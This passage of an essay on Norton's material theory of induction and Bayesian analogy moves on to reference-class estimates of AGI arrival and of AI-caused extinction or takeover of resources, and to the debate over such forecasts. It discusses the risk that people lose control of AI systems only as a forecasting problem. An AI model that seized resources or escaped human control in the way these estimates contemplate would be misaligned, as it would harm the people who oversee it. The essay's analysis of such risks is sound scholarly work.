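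Bayesians could require people to choose sensible priors, a restriction the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed and called "tempered personalism". Norton answers that what makes a prior sensible is presumably further evidence, which again comes from outside the calculation. A Bayesian might reply that people only have to give every serious hypothesis a fair hearing when they choose their priors, and that this is a rule of good conduct in inquiry. The rule would exclude the stubborn colleague's prior, but it would not determine whether to use 0.05 or 0.2.

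Another response is to measure support by something other than the posterior probability, such as the amount by which the evidence raises the probability. With likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.3, the car buyer goes from a prior of 0.50 to 0.70, a rise of 0.20, or from a prior of 0.20 to 0.37, a rise of 0.17. This measure depends on the prior, so Norton counts it as another mixture of support and opinion. The ratio of the likelihoods is 7 to 3 whatever the prior. Norton regards this ratio as the best candidate for a measure of support, because physical chances often fix the likelihoods, although he thinks it has difficulties like those of the principle of indifference.

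For an analogy, however, the likelihoods themselves are in dispute. Two people who disagree about a coin's bias can still agree on how probable three heads would be if the bias were 0.8. But the buyer chose likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.3, while a friend who thinks the two cars have little in common might choose 0.55 and 0.45, and updating on the neighbour's car would not resolve that disagreement.

The convergence results also need evidence about the target, and someone who argues purely by analogy has none. The two similar coins, each with an 80 or a 20 per cent chance of heads, show this. Suppose a thousand tosses of the source coin have convinced three people that it favours heads, and they disagree only about how likely the target coin is to have the same bias.

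| Probability that both coins have the same bias | Heads on the target before any toss of it | After one tail | After four tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

Another million tosses of the source would leave the second column unchanged, with a gap of 0.27 between the first person and the third. A single tail on the target increases the gap to 0.38, but four tails reduce it to 0.04. The target's own record soon matters more than the opinions these people started with, and by then they are no longer arguing by analogy in any important sense.

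Under Huttegger's rule, by contrast, a large enough trial on men brings the prediction for women close to 0.9 for any positive b. Doctors who chose different positive values therefore come to agree without any results from women, because they all assumed that men's results count directly towards women's. A doctor who sets b to zero stays at 0.33. If the drug helps one woman in ten, the doctors who agreed on a prediction near 0.9 are wrong.

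Physicists studying Hawking radiation face a similar limit. Laboratory experiments can bring them to agree about X, at least if they all treat it as a single claim about fluids and black holes. But if one physicist gives the black hole model a probability of 0.8 given X and another gives it 0.6, they would need evidence from black holes to resolve the disagreement.

There may also be problems in which no method can guarantee convergence to the truth. Belot investigates a family of such problems in *Objectivity and Bias*, and argues that Bayesian approaches leave no room for humility about one's prospects in certain situations. A doctor who uses Huttegger's rule with a positive b has a related difficulty. If both groups keep supplying patients, she is certain in advance that women and men will end up improving at the same rate, even if she has had no evidence about women.

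### Where Norton allows Bayesian analysis

In 2020 the philosopher of physics John Earman, a former colleague of Norton's, published a study of how Bayesian ideas can work in quantum theory. He concluded, as Norton quotes him, that *The Material Theory of Induction* undervalues the Bayesian account of inductive inference. Norton calls this a fair rebuke because his book contains so many complaints about Bayesian analysis. He says he accepts that Bayesian analysis is useful but disputes the claim that it applies everywhere. In Earman's example, the facts of quantum theory supply the probabilities. Norton rejects using probabilities by default, without showing that the facts of the case warrant them.

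Some models of analogy avoid this problem. If we draw two coins from a machine that makes matching pairs 80 per cent of the time, the facts about the machine supply the prior, and Norton would have no reason to object to the 0.68. For the black hole network, we know of no process that picks the small-scale physics of a universe at random and makes X true in a known share of cases. On Norton's view, it is therefore a fallacy to treat 0.5 as the support for X.

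A Bayesian might object that people often have to act without such facts. The car buyer has to accept or refuse the seller's warranty, so she will act as if the car's chance of lasting were above or below the break-even figure of 73 per cent, whatever Norton says about what her evidence supports. This is true, but it requires her only to choose a side of 73 per cent. She would make the same decision at 74 as at 99, so her decision doesn't show that her evidence supports either number. Norton's demand applies if she says that her neighbour's car supports a probability of 70 per cent, but not if she says that she will use 70 per cent for want of anything better.

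It is less clear how far Norton would allow formal methods in analogy. Bartha complains that Norton accepts local logics for other kinds of induction, including Bayesian ones, but makes no such compromise for analogy, and calls this "extreme materialism". Norton replies that an account with both formal and material elements seems quite possible and could be useful in practice. Bartha also notes that a fact of analogy can be probabilistic. For example, 80 per cent of drugs of a certain kind might work about as well in women as in men. Norton could accept this as a fact of analogy, and a Bayesian could use the percentage in a model.

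### Analogies that end in a general fact

Bartha's main objection is that scientists often reach the fact of analogy last. Norton's account fits Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and compared them to peaks on Earth that catch the sun before the plains do. Optics supported the general fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places, and the conclusion followed from that fact.

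In other analogies, the guess comes before the general fact that would support it. The three medians of a triangle (the lines from each corner to the middle of the opposite side) meet in a single point. By analogy, a mathematician may guess that the four medians of a tetrahedron do too. A theorem covers both cases, but she can make the guess without it, and the analogy becomes unnecessary once she has the theorem. Bartha thinks that in such cases the possibility of a general fact serves as a goal that guides the reasoning.

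He also describes an analogy that failed. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. George Stoney and others compared this to a violin string or tuning fork, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like strings, because that was what they hoped to find out. Bartha regards the analogy as a reasonable basis for research at the time, but by Norton's standard it had no warrant.

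Norton accepts this consequence. The lines come from quantum jumps in the atom, not from vibrations like those of a string, so the supposed fact of analogy was false and the inference was a fallacy. He says his theory is about what makes an inference good, not how scientists discover good ones.

Another critic, Benjamin Genta, worried that the theory gives no guidance on which fact to look for. Norton advises learning as much as possible about both source and target. One of Genta's examples compares a general besieging a city to a doctor treating a tumour with radiation, and Norton thinks the analogy is weak as it stands. It would become stronger if the harm to civilians and the harm to healthy tissue both grew faster than the force used. Suppose the harm to healthy tissue grows with the square of a beam's strength. One beam of strength 10 then does 100 units of harm, while ten beams of strength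 1 from different directions do 10 units in total. If the same law held for armies and civilians, the general should also divide his forces. The argument would then be very strong without anyone having assigned it a probability.

Norton's reply works on the narrow point, because an account of what makes an inference good doesn't have to describe the order in which people think. But the reply limits what his theory can do for someone who wants a probability before the facts are known. Suppose a physicist in Stoney's time gave a probability of 0.3 to the idea that atoms vibrate like strings. Suppose she also gave whole-number ratios a probability of 0.9 if atoms did vibrate this way and 0.1 if they did not. Combining these opinions, she should have given such ratios a probability of 0.34. Norton's verdict that the analogy had no warrant depends on quantum physics that nobody had yet discovered,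 so someone choosing experiments at the time could not have used it. They could have used the 0.34, although it was poorly supported.

Bartha's theory does apply before the facts are known, though it doesn't produce a number either. He justifies an analogy by imagining a time when less was known about the familiar case. Schaumann, for example, noticed that meperidine curves the tails of mice as morphine does. If he had known about morphine's effect on tails but not yet that it kills pain, he should not have dismissed the idea that it does, since he might later have come to take it seriously. He was in the same position with meperidine, so he should not have dismissed the idea that it kills pain either. The argument requires that the two drugs share at least one feature that matters to the effect, and that no such feature is known to be missing in meperidine. Its conclusion is only that the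 hypothesis deserves a test.

### When facts supply a number

If Bayesians have to explain where their numbers come from, we can also ask Norton how strong an inference is once the facts are known. In one of his favourite examples, Marie Curie concluded from only a few small samples of radium chloride that all of it forms crystals like those of barium chloride. Mineralogists of her time had found that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form, and on Norton's account this fact warranted her conclusion. He also lists what might have gone wrong, such as a different temperature, faster evaporation or an impurity, and judges the risk to have been small but real.

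Most scientists would be satisfied with this answer, but it is no more precise than "probably". The strength of the inference depends on the word "generally" in the warranting fact, which has no number attached. Norton holds that such facts license inferences by what they mean, as "if A then B" allows us to infer B from A. We can therefore expect an exact degree of support only when the content of the fact is itself exact.

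Some facts do supply probabilities, such as the physical chances that *Why Not Bayes* accepts as a source. The used cars could become such a case. Suppose both gearboxes came from one production run of a thousand, and service records show that 700 of them lasted five years. If nothing sets the car for sale apart from the rest of the run, the facts support a probability of 70 per cent that its gearbox will last five years. The buyer has then replaced the analogy with a frequency, and the neighbour's car hardly matters because it is only one of the thousand.

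It must also be true that nothing sets this car apart. If the seller is selling it because the gears have started to slip, 70 per cent is much too high. Owners may be more likely to sell cars that are about to fail, and the buyer would need records of sold cars to know how much more likely. So the material theory yields a number under roughly the same conditions as a reference class does, and the buyer still has a similar problem in deciding whether her car belongs in the class.

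*Why Not Bayes* allows that, where the facts are less orderly, there may be good inductive inferences that no calculus can describe. This helps explain why Norton's theorem does not refute his own theory, since he never claimed that we could compute every strength of support. But a person who wants to know whether her analogy deserves a probability of 55 or 70 per cent may have to accept that there is no answer.

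Even complete knowledge of the facts may not settle which probabilities, or which logic, they warrant. Norton argues that in a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number (1, 2, 3 and so on), the chance that the winning ticket is in a given set can depend only on how many tickets are in the set and how many are outside it. We can pair the even numbers one to one with the multiples of four (2 with 4, 4 with 8, 6 with 12), and we can also pair the odd numbers with the numbers that are not multiples of four. So the winning number must be as likely to be a multiple of four as to be even. These chances can't be ordinary probabilities, because probabilities add, and the probability of an even number would also have to include the probability of an even number that is not a multiple of four.

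Matthew Parker agrees with Norton that the facts should determine which logic to use, but disagrees about which logic the facts of the lottery support. Whenever a multiple of four wins, an even number wins too, but not the reverse, so Parker ranks a multiple of four as strictly less likely than an even number. To do so, he has to give up comparing the even numbers with the odd ones. Norton says he would accept Parker's logic if further analysis showed that the facts determine it. They agree on every fact about the lottery, but still need to judge what fairness requires before they can say how strongly those facts support an even number winning.

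## Probabilities for AI drawn from precedents, 2021 to 2023

The car buyer could replace her analogy with a frequency once she had service records for a thousand gearboxes. No such records exist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost any mental task. Anyone who wants a probability for when AGI will arrive, or for the harm it might do, has to start from past cases that resemble it in some respect, such as earlier inventions or the spread of humans among other animals. Two reports did this in detail between 2021 and 2023. Both list most of their inputs, so we can separate the calculations from the judgments.

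### A rule of succession for AGI

Davidson (2021) estimated the probability that somebody would develop AGI by the end of 2036. He wrote the report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and afterwards heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that they had not yet built AGI. He asked what that person could reasonably believe in 2021.

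Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which is the Johnson-Carnap rule for two outcomes with both a's equal to 1. Laplace used it to calculate that after N sunrises in a row, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. After 64 failures, the rule gives a probability of 1/66 for success in the next year and 20 per cent for success within the next sixteen years.

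But the same rule gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance in the first ten. Davidson objects that highly ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the ten-year chance falls to 83 per cent, and with monthly trials it rises to 99 per cent. Norton found the same fault in calculi that count possibilities.

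Davidson therefore made two of Laplace's assumptions adjustable. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, v, is the number of imaginary successes we add to the record, along with v(N − 1) imaginary failures. After n real failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2 and v is 1. A larger v means more imaginary trials, so real failures lower the probability more slowly. With one virtual success, the chance of succeeding within the next m trials is

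$$\frac{m}{N + n + m - 1}$$

because most of the terms cancel when we multiply the chances of failure together.

Dividing time more finely now leaves the result unchanged, provided that we adjust N to match. Suppose we think AGI had a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the first twenty years of research. N must then be 181 for yearly trials and 2,161 for monthly ones, and after 64 years of failure both give 6.2 per cent for the next sixteen years. But somebody has to choose the 10 per cent, just as the botanist had to choose which colours to start from.

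If seventy years of research, from 1956 to 2025, have failed, then with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/129, or 7.8 per cent. It is 2.6 per cent if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and 0.9 per cent if it is 1/1000.

The seventy failures lower an optimist's estimate much more than a sceptic's. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance of success within ten years was 17 per cent at the outset and 7.8 per cent after the failures. With 1/1000, it fell only from 1.0 to 0.9 per cent, because a person who expected AGI to take about a thousand years learns very little from seventy years without it. Davidson concludes that the record of failure can't by itself justify a very low probability. Someone who gives AGI a 1 per cent chance by 2036 must be relying mostly on what she would have believed before the research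 began.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson chose this number by comparing AGI with four reference classes. The table also shows what each of his figures implies for the ten years after seventy failures.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance in the next ten years | Davidson's rating of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | above 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% | most informative |
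| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | below 5.6%, or 2.6% | weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% | somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% | least informative |

For the first class, he listed eleven advances, which took a median of 75 years to complete. The list includes only successes, so his conservative estimate gives AGI only a 25 per cent chance of arriving within a hundred years of research, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50 per cent chance within fifty years.

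The second class serves as a check on the first-trial probability. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each gets a high first-trial probability, the method will predict several revolutions per decade. Davidson expected fewer than half a technology from such a list in ten years, so he set an upper limit on the probability. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the online post that introduced his work, argued that the same prior should apply to other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading and accurate forecasting more than ten years ahead. Anyone who gives mind reading and AGI different probabilities must have a reason beyond their membership in these classes.

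For the third class, Davidson assumed that history contains two transformative developments and that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI is only one possible kind of transformative development, so this class also gives an upper limit on its probability. The fourth figure comes from data that the research group AI Impacts collected on how long mathematicians took to resolve conjectures. Davidson considers these the best data of the four classes but doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

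He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure, without using a formula to combine the classes. He wrote that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three. He chose the four classes because he could get a number from each, and admitted that others might be more relevant.

The choice of reference class affects the probability, but in this case the interpretation of the class affects it more. Someone who accepts only the class Davidson considers most informative can still get a probability of AGI anywhere from 0.3 to 7.8 per cent for the next ten years, depending on how far she corrects for the missing failures and how much harder she thinks AGI is than the projects on the list. These decisions are external inductive content in Norton's sense.

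### What counts as a trial

The framework can handle a trivial change in the definition of a trial, such as from years to months, but other changes affect the result. Davidson also considered defining a trial as a 1 per cent increase in either the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI or the largest amount of computing used to develop a single system. The history of failure is the same under all three definitions, but his central estimates for the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4 per cent with calendar years, 8 per cent with research effort and 15 per cent with computing.

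The estimates differ because research effort and computing were growing fast, so the years up to 2036 would contain unusually many trials. To count trials by research effort, Davidson had to say what growth rate he had implicitly assumed for the field when he chose 1/300. He took 4.3 per cent a year, the average for research in the United States, and compared it with growth of about 11 per cent in AI papers. If he had assumed 8.6 per cent, the estimate would have been 5.1 per cent instead of 8 per cent.

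For the definition based on computing, Davidson had to decide how many doublings of computing are worth one doubling of research. He based his answer on image recognition, where better methods had cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half doublings. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and $100 million of spending on the largest system by 2036, AGI has a 7 per cent chance if five doublings of computing are worth one of research. The chance is 13 per cent if the ratio is one, and 4.4 per cent if it is ten. Davidson also used estimates of the computing performed by human brains and by evolution, although he did not literally believe the hypotheses behind them. These helped to raise his central estimate for this definition to 15 per cent.

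The date of the first trial is also a choice. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an online guide to the framework, objected that it makes no sense to treat a "first trial" as clear-cut. Davidson tried several dates, using yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/100. Starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9 to 12 per cent. Starting in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.22 per cent. He replied that ancient years should count for less because technology changed more slowly then. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the figure was between 4 and 5 per cent. This defence is sensible, but it relies on a claim about history that is not part of the rule of succession.

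Davidson combined different versions of the model, much as Skyrms did with his rules for the wheel of fortune, and adjusted their weights to reflect the failures. For example, if first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weight, 64 failures reduce the weight of the first to 7 per cent and raise that of the last to 56 per cent. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if the weights had stayed equal. In his central estimate, Davidson gave each of the three definitions of a trial an initial weight of 30 per cent and gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI.

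The result was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. More cautious inputs gave 1 per cent and more aggressive ones 18 per cent. This range comes from combinations of inputs that Davidson finds plausible, so it doesn't measure how likely a better-informed estimate is to fall within it.

Davidson states nearly all of this himself. He calls the choice of reference classes highly subjective, says he set the weights by intuition, and provides a tool that lets readers enter their own. He defends some inputs better than others. To choose the number of virtual successes, v, he looked at what different values would imply. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and v is 0.1, fifty failures reduce the probability to 1/600, which he finds too large a change. If v is 10, they reduce it only to 1/105, which he finds too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Checking implications is a reasonable way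 to find out what one believes, but he also sometimes adjusted inputs because of the probabilities of AGI they produced. In those cases, the output isn't independent support for his opinion about those probabilities.

He also concedes that a constant chance of success per trial is unrealistic. One of his variations requires several independent achievements, which makes success in the early years much less likely. If the chance of success within the first hundred years stays the same, requiring two achievements instead of one raises the figure for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent. The change is small partly because the model doesn't specify how many achievements remain.

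A more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close existing systems are to AGI, which he notes is the most important evidence for some people. His figures are therefore prior probabilities for others to update. He made one such update himself, which lowers his central estimate for 2036 to 4.6 per cent if nobody builds AGI by 2025. This calculation does not include the progress that AI systems made in those years.

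This work led Davidson to distrust priors that appeal to simplicity or symmetry, including Laplace's, and to recommend basing priors on broader reference classes where possible. Norton would presumably welcome the distrust. The recommendation is harder to reconcile with the material theory, under which a reference class warrants a probability only if some fact makes its members a good guide to the new case. Davidson has reasons to think his classes are relevant, but he calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

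### Six reference classes for catastrophe

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) used reference classes to estimate the probability that superhuman AGI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's present resources that it comes to control. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years after superhuman AGI arrives.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
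|---|---|---|
| Species much more capable than those before them | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0.005% | |
| Governments and corporations | | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | |

For the first class, he looked at what happened to other animals when humans appeared. About half of megafauna species, the largest animals, went extinct after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other that had caused extinctions. Dividing the one-half by eight gives 6.25 per cent, and dividing it by the 450 primate species gives 0.11 per cent. He included all three figures, along with others such as the effect of invasive mammals on island birds. For control of resources, he used measures such as the share of land that humans occupy.

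These animals died out over thousands of years, so he also had to decide how much would happen in fifty years. He averaged two assumptions. The first was that an AI changes the world as slowly as a new species does, so fifty years is too short for anything comparable to human history. The second was that the pace depends on how much computing the AI performs, in which case fifty years is long enough for all of that change.

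The figures for known threats come from evidence such as the frequency of large asteroids and exploding stars, and the number of deaths in past biological attacks. He extrapolated from those attacks to eight billion deaths using a power law, a statistical curve in which very large death tolls are rare but not negligible. He used shares of spending, jobs and assets for governments and corporations, which he regards as in some sense more intelligent than individuals.

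Earlier inventions show most clearly how the result depends on counting. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those that might have seemed to threaten extinction when they were new. None of them caused it. He then used a Jeffreys prior, which amounts to the Johnson-Carnap rule with two outcomes and both a's equal to 0.5. After k inventions without an extinction, the probability that the next one causes it is

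$$\frac{0.5}{k + 1}$$

Freitas-Groff's fifty-year figure was 5 per cent when he grouped the inventions into categories, which corresponds to nine categories. It fell to 0.6 per cent when he counted the same inventions one by one, which corresponds to about 81. The choice of prior matters too, since Laplace's rule would give 9 per cent for the nine categories. He says these estimates depend heavily on the prior because nobody has observed a human extinction, and he suggests treating them as something like an upper limit.

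For AI systems so far, he fitted curves to the number of people killed or otherwise harmed, using a database of incidents. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the yearly chance of eight billion deaths is effectively zero. If they follow a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, it can be as high as 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and he warns readers to be very sceptical of the results. The figures for control come from forecasts of how much work AI could automate.

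The last class covers recalls and safety problems in cars, drugs and meat. Its estimates range from about 1 in 5 billion, for the chance of dying from recalled meat, to 58.5 per cent, for the share of car models that manufacturers eventually recall. Anyone using this class has to decide which kind of defect corresponds to extinction. Freitas-Groff found this class nearly the least informative of the six.

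### Averaging the classes

Freitas-Groff gave most weight to the species class, then to known threats, and much less to the rest. He weighted estimates equally by default, but gave less weight to those that largely repeated one another, and sometimes departed from equal weights because the intuitive case for a class seemed strong. He published the weights in a spreadsheet and encouraged readers to try others.

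With equal weights, Freitas-Groff's averages for the five extinction classes give a probability of 2.6 per cent. Relying only on species gives 6.7 per cent, while relying only on known threats gives 0.005 per cent, less than a thousandth as much. Splitting known threats into three classes (asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks), each with the old average of 0.005 per cent, and weighting all seven classes equally lowers the probability of extinction from 2.6 to 1.9 per cent. Freitas-Groff's reduction for overlapping estimates is meant to prevent this, but somebody still has to judge which classes overlap.

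The type of average makes an even larger difference, changing the answer by a factor of more than a hundred. Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean for extinction is 3.75 per cent, while his geometric mean, which he calculates from odds, is 0.03 per cent. With estimates of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent, for example, the arithmetic mean is about 5 per cent and the geometric mean about 0.1 per cent. If exactly one class is the right guide, and each class's weight is the probability that it is the right one, the probability calculus requires the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean keeps one high estimate from dominating the result. Freitas-Groff reports both and doesn't argue for either.

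For control of resources, the two means are 16 and 26 per cent. These are harder to interpret, because some of the underlying figures are fractions and others are probabilities. Governments may hold 20 per cent of some resource, whereas the figure for inventions is the chance that one transforms the world. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that this is a different way of thinking about control. His average for AI's share of the economy also appears to be wrong, since it is 30.5 per cent and the lowest estimate he lists is 34.3.

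Overall, he concluded that the probability of extinction from AGI by 2070 lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, and that AGI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of the resources humans now control. He doesn't derive the ends of these ranges in the text. The 2070 date also requires an assumption about when superhuman AI arrives, because the fifty years begin then. If it arrived in 2045, only half of that period would have passed by 2070.

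He concludes from the ranges that worry about extinction doesn't depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of extinction above one half. AI control of resources seems much more likely than extinction, which surprised him. He places the risk of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, between the two. He describes the exercise as rough and non-academic, and he does not recommend these priors as the final word.

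Freitas-Groff also responds to the objection that such work ends in "reference class tennis", in which each side counters with its favourite precedent. He concedes that there are many precedents to choose from, but thinks it helps to know which ones a person needs to reach a given number. Among his classes, only the megafauna that disappeared after humans arrived give a probability of extinction well above 10 or 20 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent therefore has to treat that case as special or rely on evidence other than reference classes. He thinks the case may be special because humans are probably the most intelligent species in the comparison.

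## The dispute over AI probabilities, and what form an answer can take, 2024 to 2026

Freitas-Groff invited readers who disliked his weights to try others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that none of the precedents is close enough to human extinction by AI to support a reliable probability. They object only to using such forecasts in public policy. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine rather than only a probability.

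### Three ways to defend a probability

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. Using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice of past cases matters more for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that forecasters could group a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

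Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has one clearly correct class, but they think the lack is much greater for extinction by AI. Others have compared it to the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons bears on the main uncertainties, which in their view are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

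A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Scientists can estimate the risk of human extinction from an asteroid, though it has never happened, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer from them how often large ones occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI requires by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, but this assumption is far shakier than those about asteroids, and it has no bearing on loss of control.

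That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. Few people changed their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

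Success at predicting elections is poor evidence of skill at predicting extinction, so it gives little support to an extinction probability that a forecaster can't explain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the usual scores can't detect someone who exaggerates small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster came out ahead.

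This overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answered the same questions, they would differ only on the one in a hundred about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to detect exaggeration. If all the questions were about events that rare, roughly a thousand would be enough. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about events that resemble human extinction. The shortage of similar cases therefore undermines the estimate and also prevents anyone from checking the forecaster.

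### What forecasters reply

Some people who work in forecasting think that giving up numerical probabilities would make matters worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", but one reader may take that word to mean one in a thousand, while another takes it to mean one in a billion.

Inconsistencies are also easier to spot when people state their estimates in numbers rather than words. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid at 1 per cent. She says that after such an attack she would raise her estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of an event that would justify an estimate of one in a thousand already makes the risk at least one in 100,000.

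A series of forecasts can also show how opinion changes with the evidence. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Some commentators still ruled it out that week. But those forecasters could watch an army assemble, and they soon learned whether they were right. People forecasting extinction by 2100 have no comparable evidence to watch, and events will not soon test their forecasts.

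These replies defend probabilities as consistent and useful. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that the evidence doesn't support the probabilities and that officials can't justify them to the public. Both sides may be right, because a number can help two people find out where they disagree and still be a bad basis for a law.

They also agree about much of forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor favour predictions of definite milestones, such as test scores or effects on employment, because people can check them. Narayanan is now a co-author of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduces LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly about AI's progress and effects.

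Forecasters have done poorly on some questions whose answers can be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, AI systems' scores on hard tests rose faster than most panellists had predicted for the near term. Defenders of forecasting suggest that if AI progress keeps surprising people, we should trust them less about the risk of extinction. This is itself an argument by analogy, with short-run questions about AI as the source and extinction as the target. It is a good argument if the same knowledge helps with both. Knowing how fast test scores rise probably helps in predicting when powerful systems will arrive, but it is less clear that it helps in predicting whether people will keep control of them.

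### Uniqueness and warrant

Norton's theory would rule out many of the same numbers, but uniqueness matters less in it. As with bismuth and wax, the inference depends on whether some fact connects the past cases to the new one, not on how many past cases there are.

The asteroid example supports Norton. Extinction by asteroid would be as unprecedented for humanity as extinction by AI, yet we can estimate its probability because we know facts that connect small impacts to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor count this partly as deduction from a theory. Norton would call it an inductive inference that facts of physics warrant. Either way, we don't know such a connecting fact for AI, and the novelty of the event is at most a sign that we may not know one.

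Freitas-Groff makes a comparison with the large animals that died out after humans arrived. To use it, a forecaster has to say why they died out and whether the same cause would operate between AI systems and people. If they died out because humans hunted them and they had no defence against a new predator, the question is whether people would be similarly defenceless against AI. A shared mechanism might exist even between things as different as mammoths and computer programs, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in saying that such classes provide no evidence about loss of control. But a forecaster who has not established the mechanism can't use it to support her forecast, and on Norton's view giving the class a small weight doesn't solve this problem.

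Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Norton about what choosing a class involves. They think that in practice the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition. Norton thinks that this intuition can be wrong and that investigation may show that it was. Someone who accepts his view should ask for more research into the precedents before discarding them.

### What the forecasts of 2026 rest on

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecasts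 were a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying these by 80 per cent gives about 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, although there may be no single expert who holds that combination of views.

These probabilities are judgements. The panellists write down their reasons, which may include trends and precedents, but nobody calculates the probabilities from them. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts, neither of which is shown by a median.

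What a survey measures is also easy to misread. Readers objected that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had presented some figures as the probabilities of scenarios, when panellists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each one, and the institute corrected the report. A panellist can be sure that 40 per cent of the panel will choose a scenario without giving that scenario a probability of 40 per cent.

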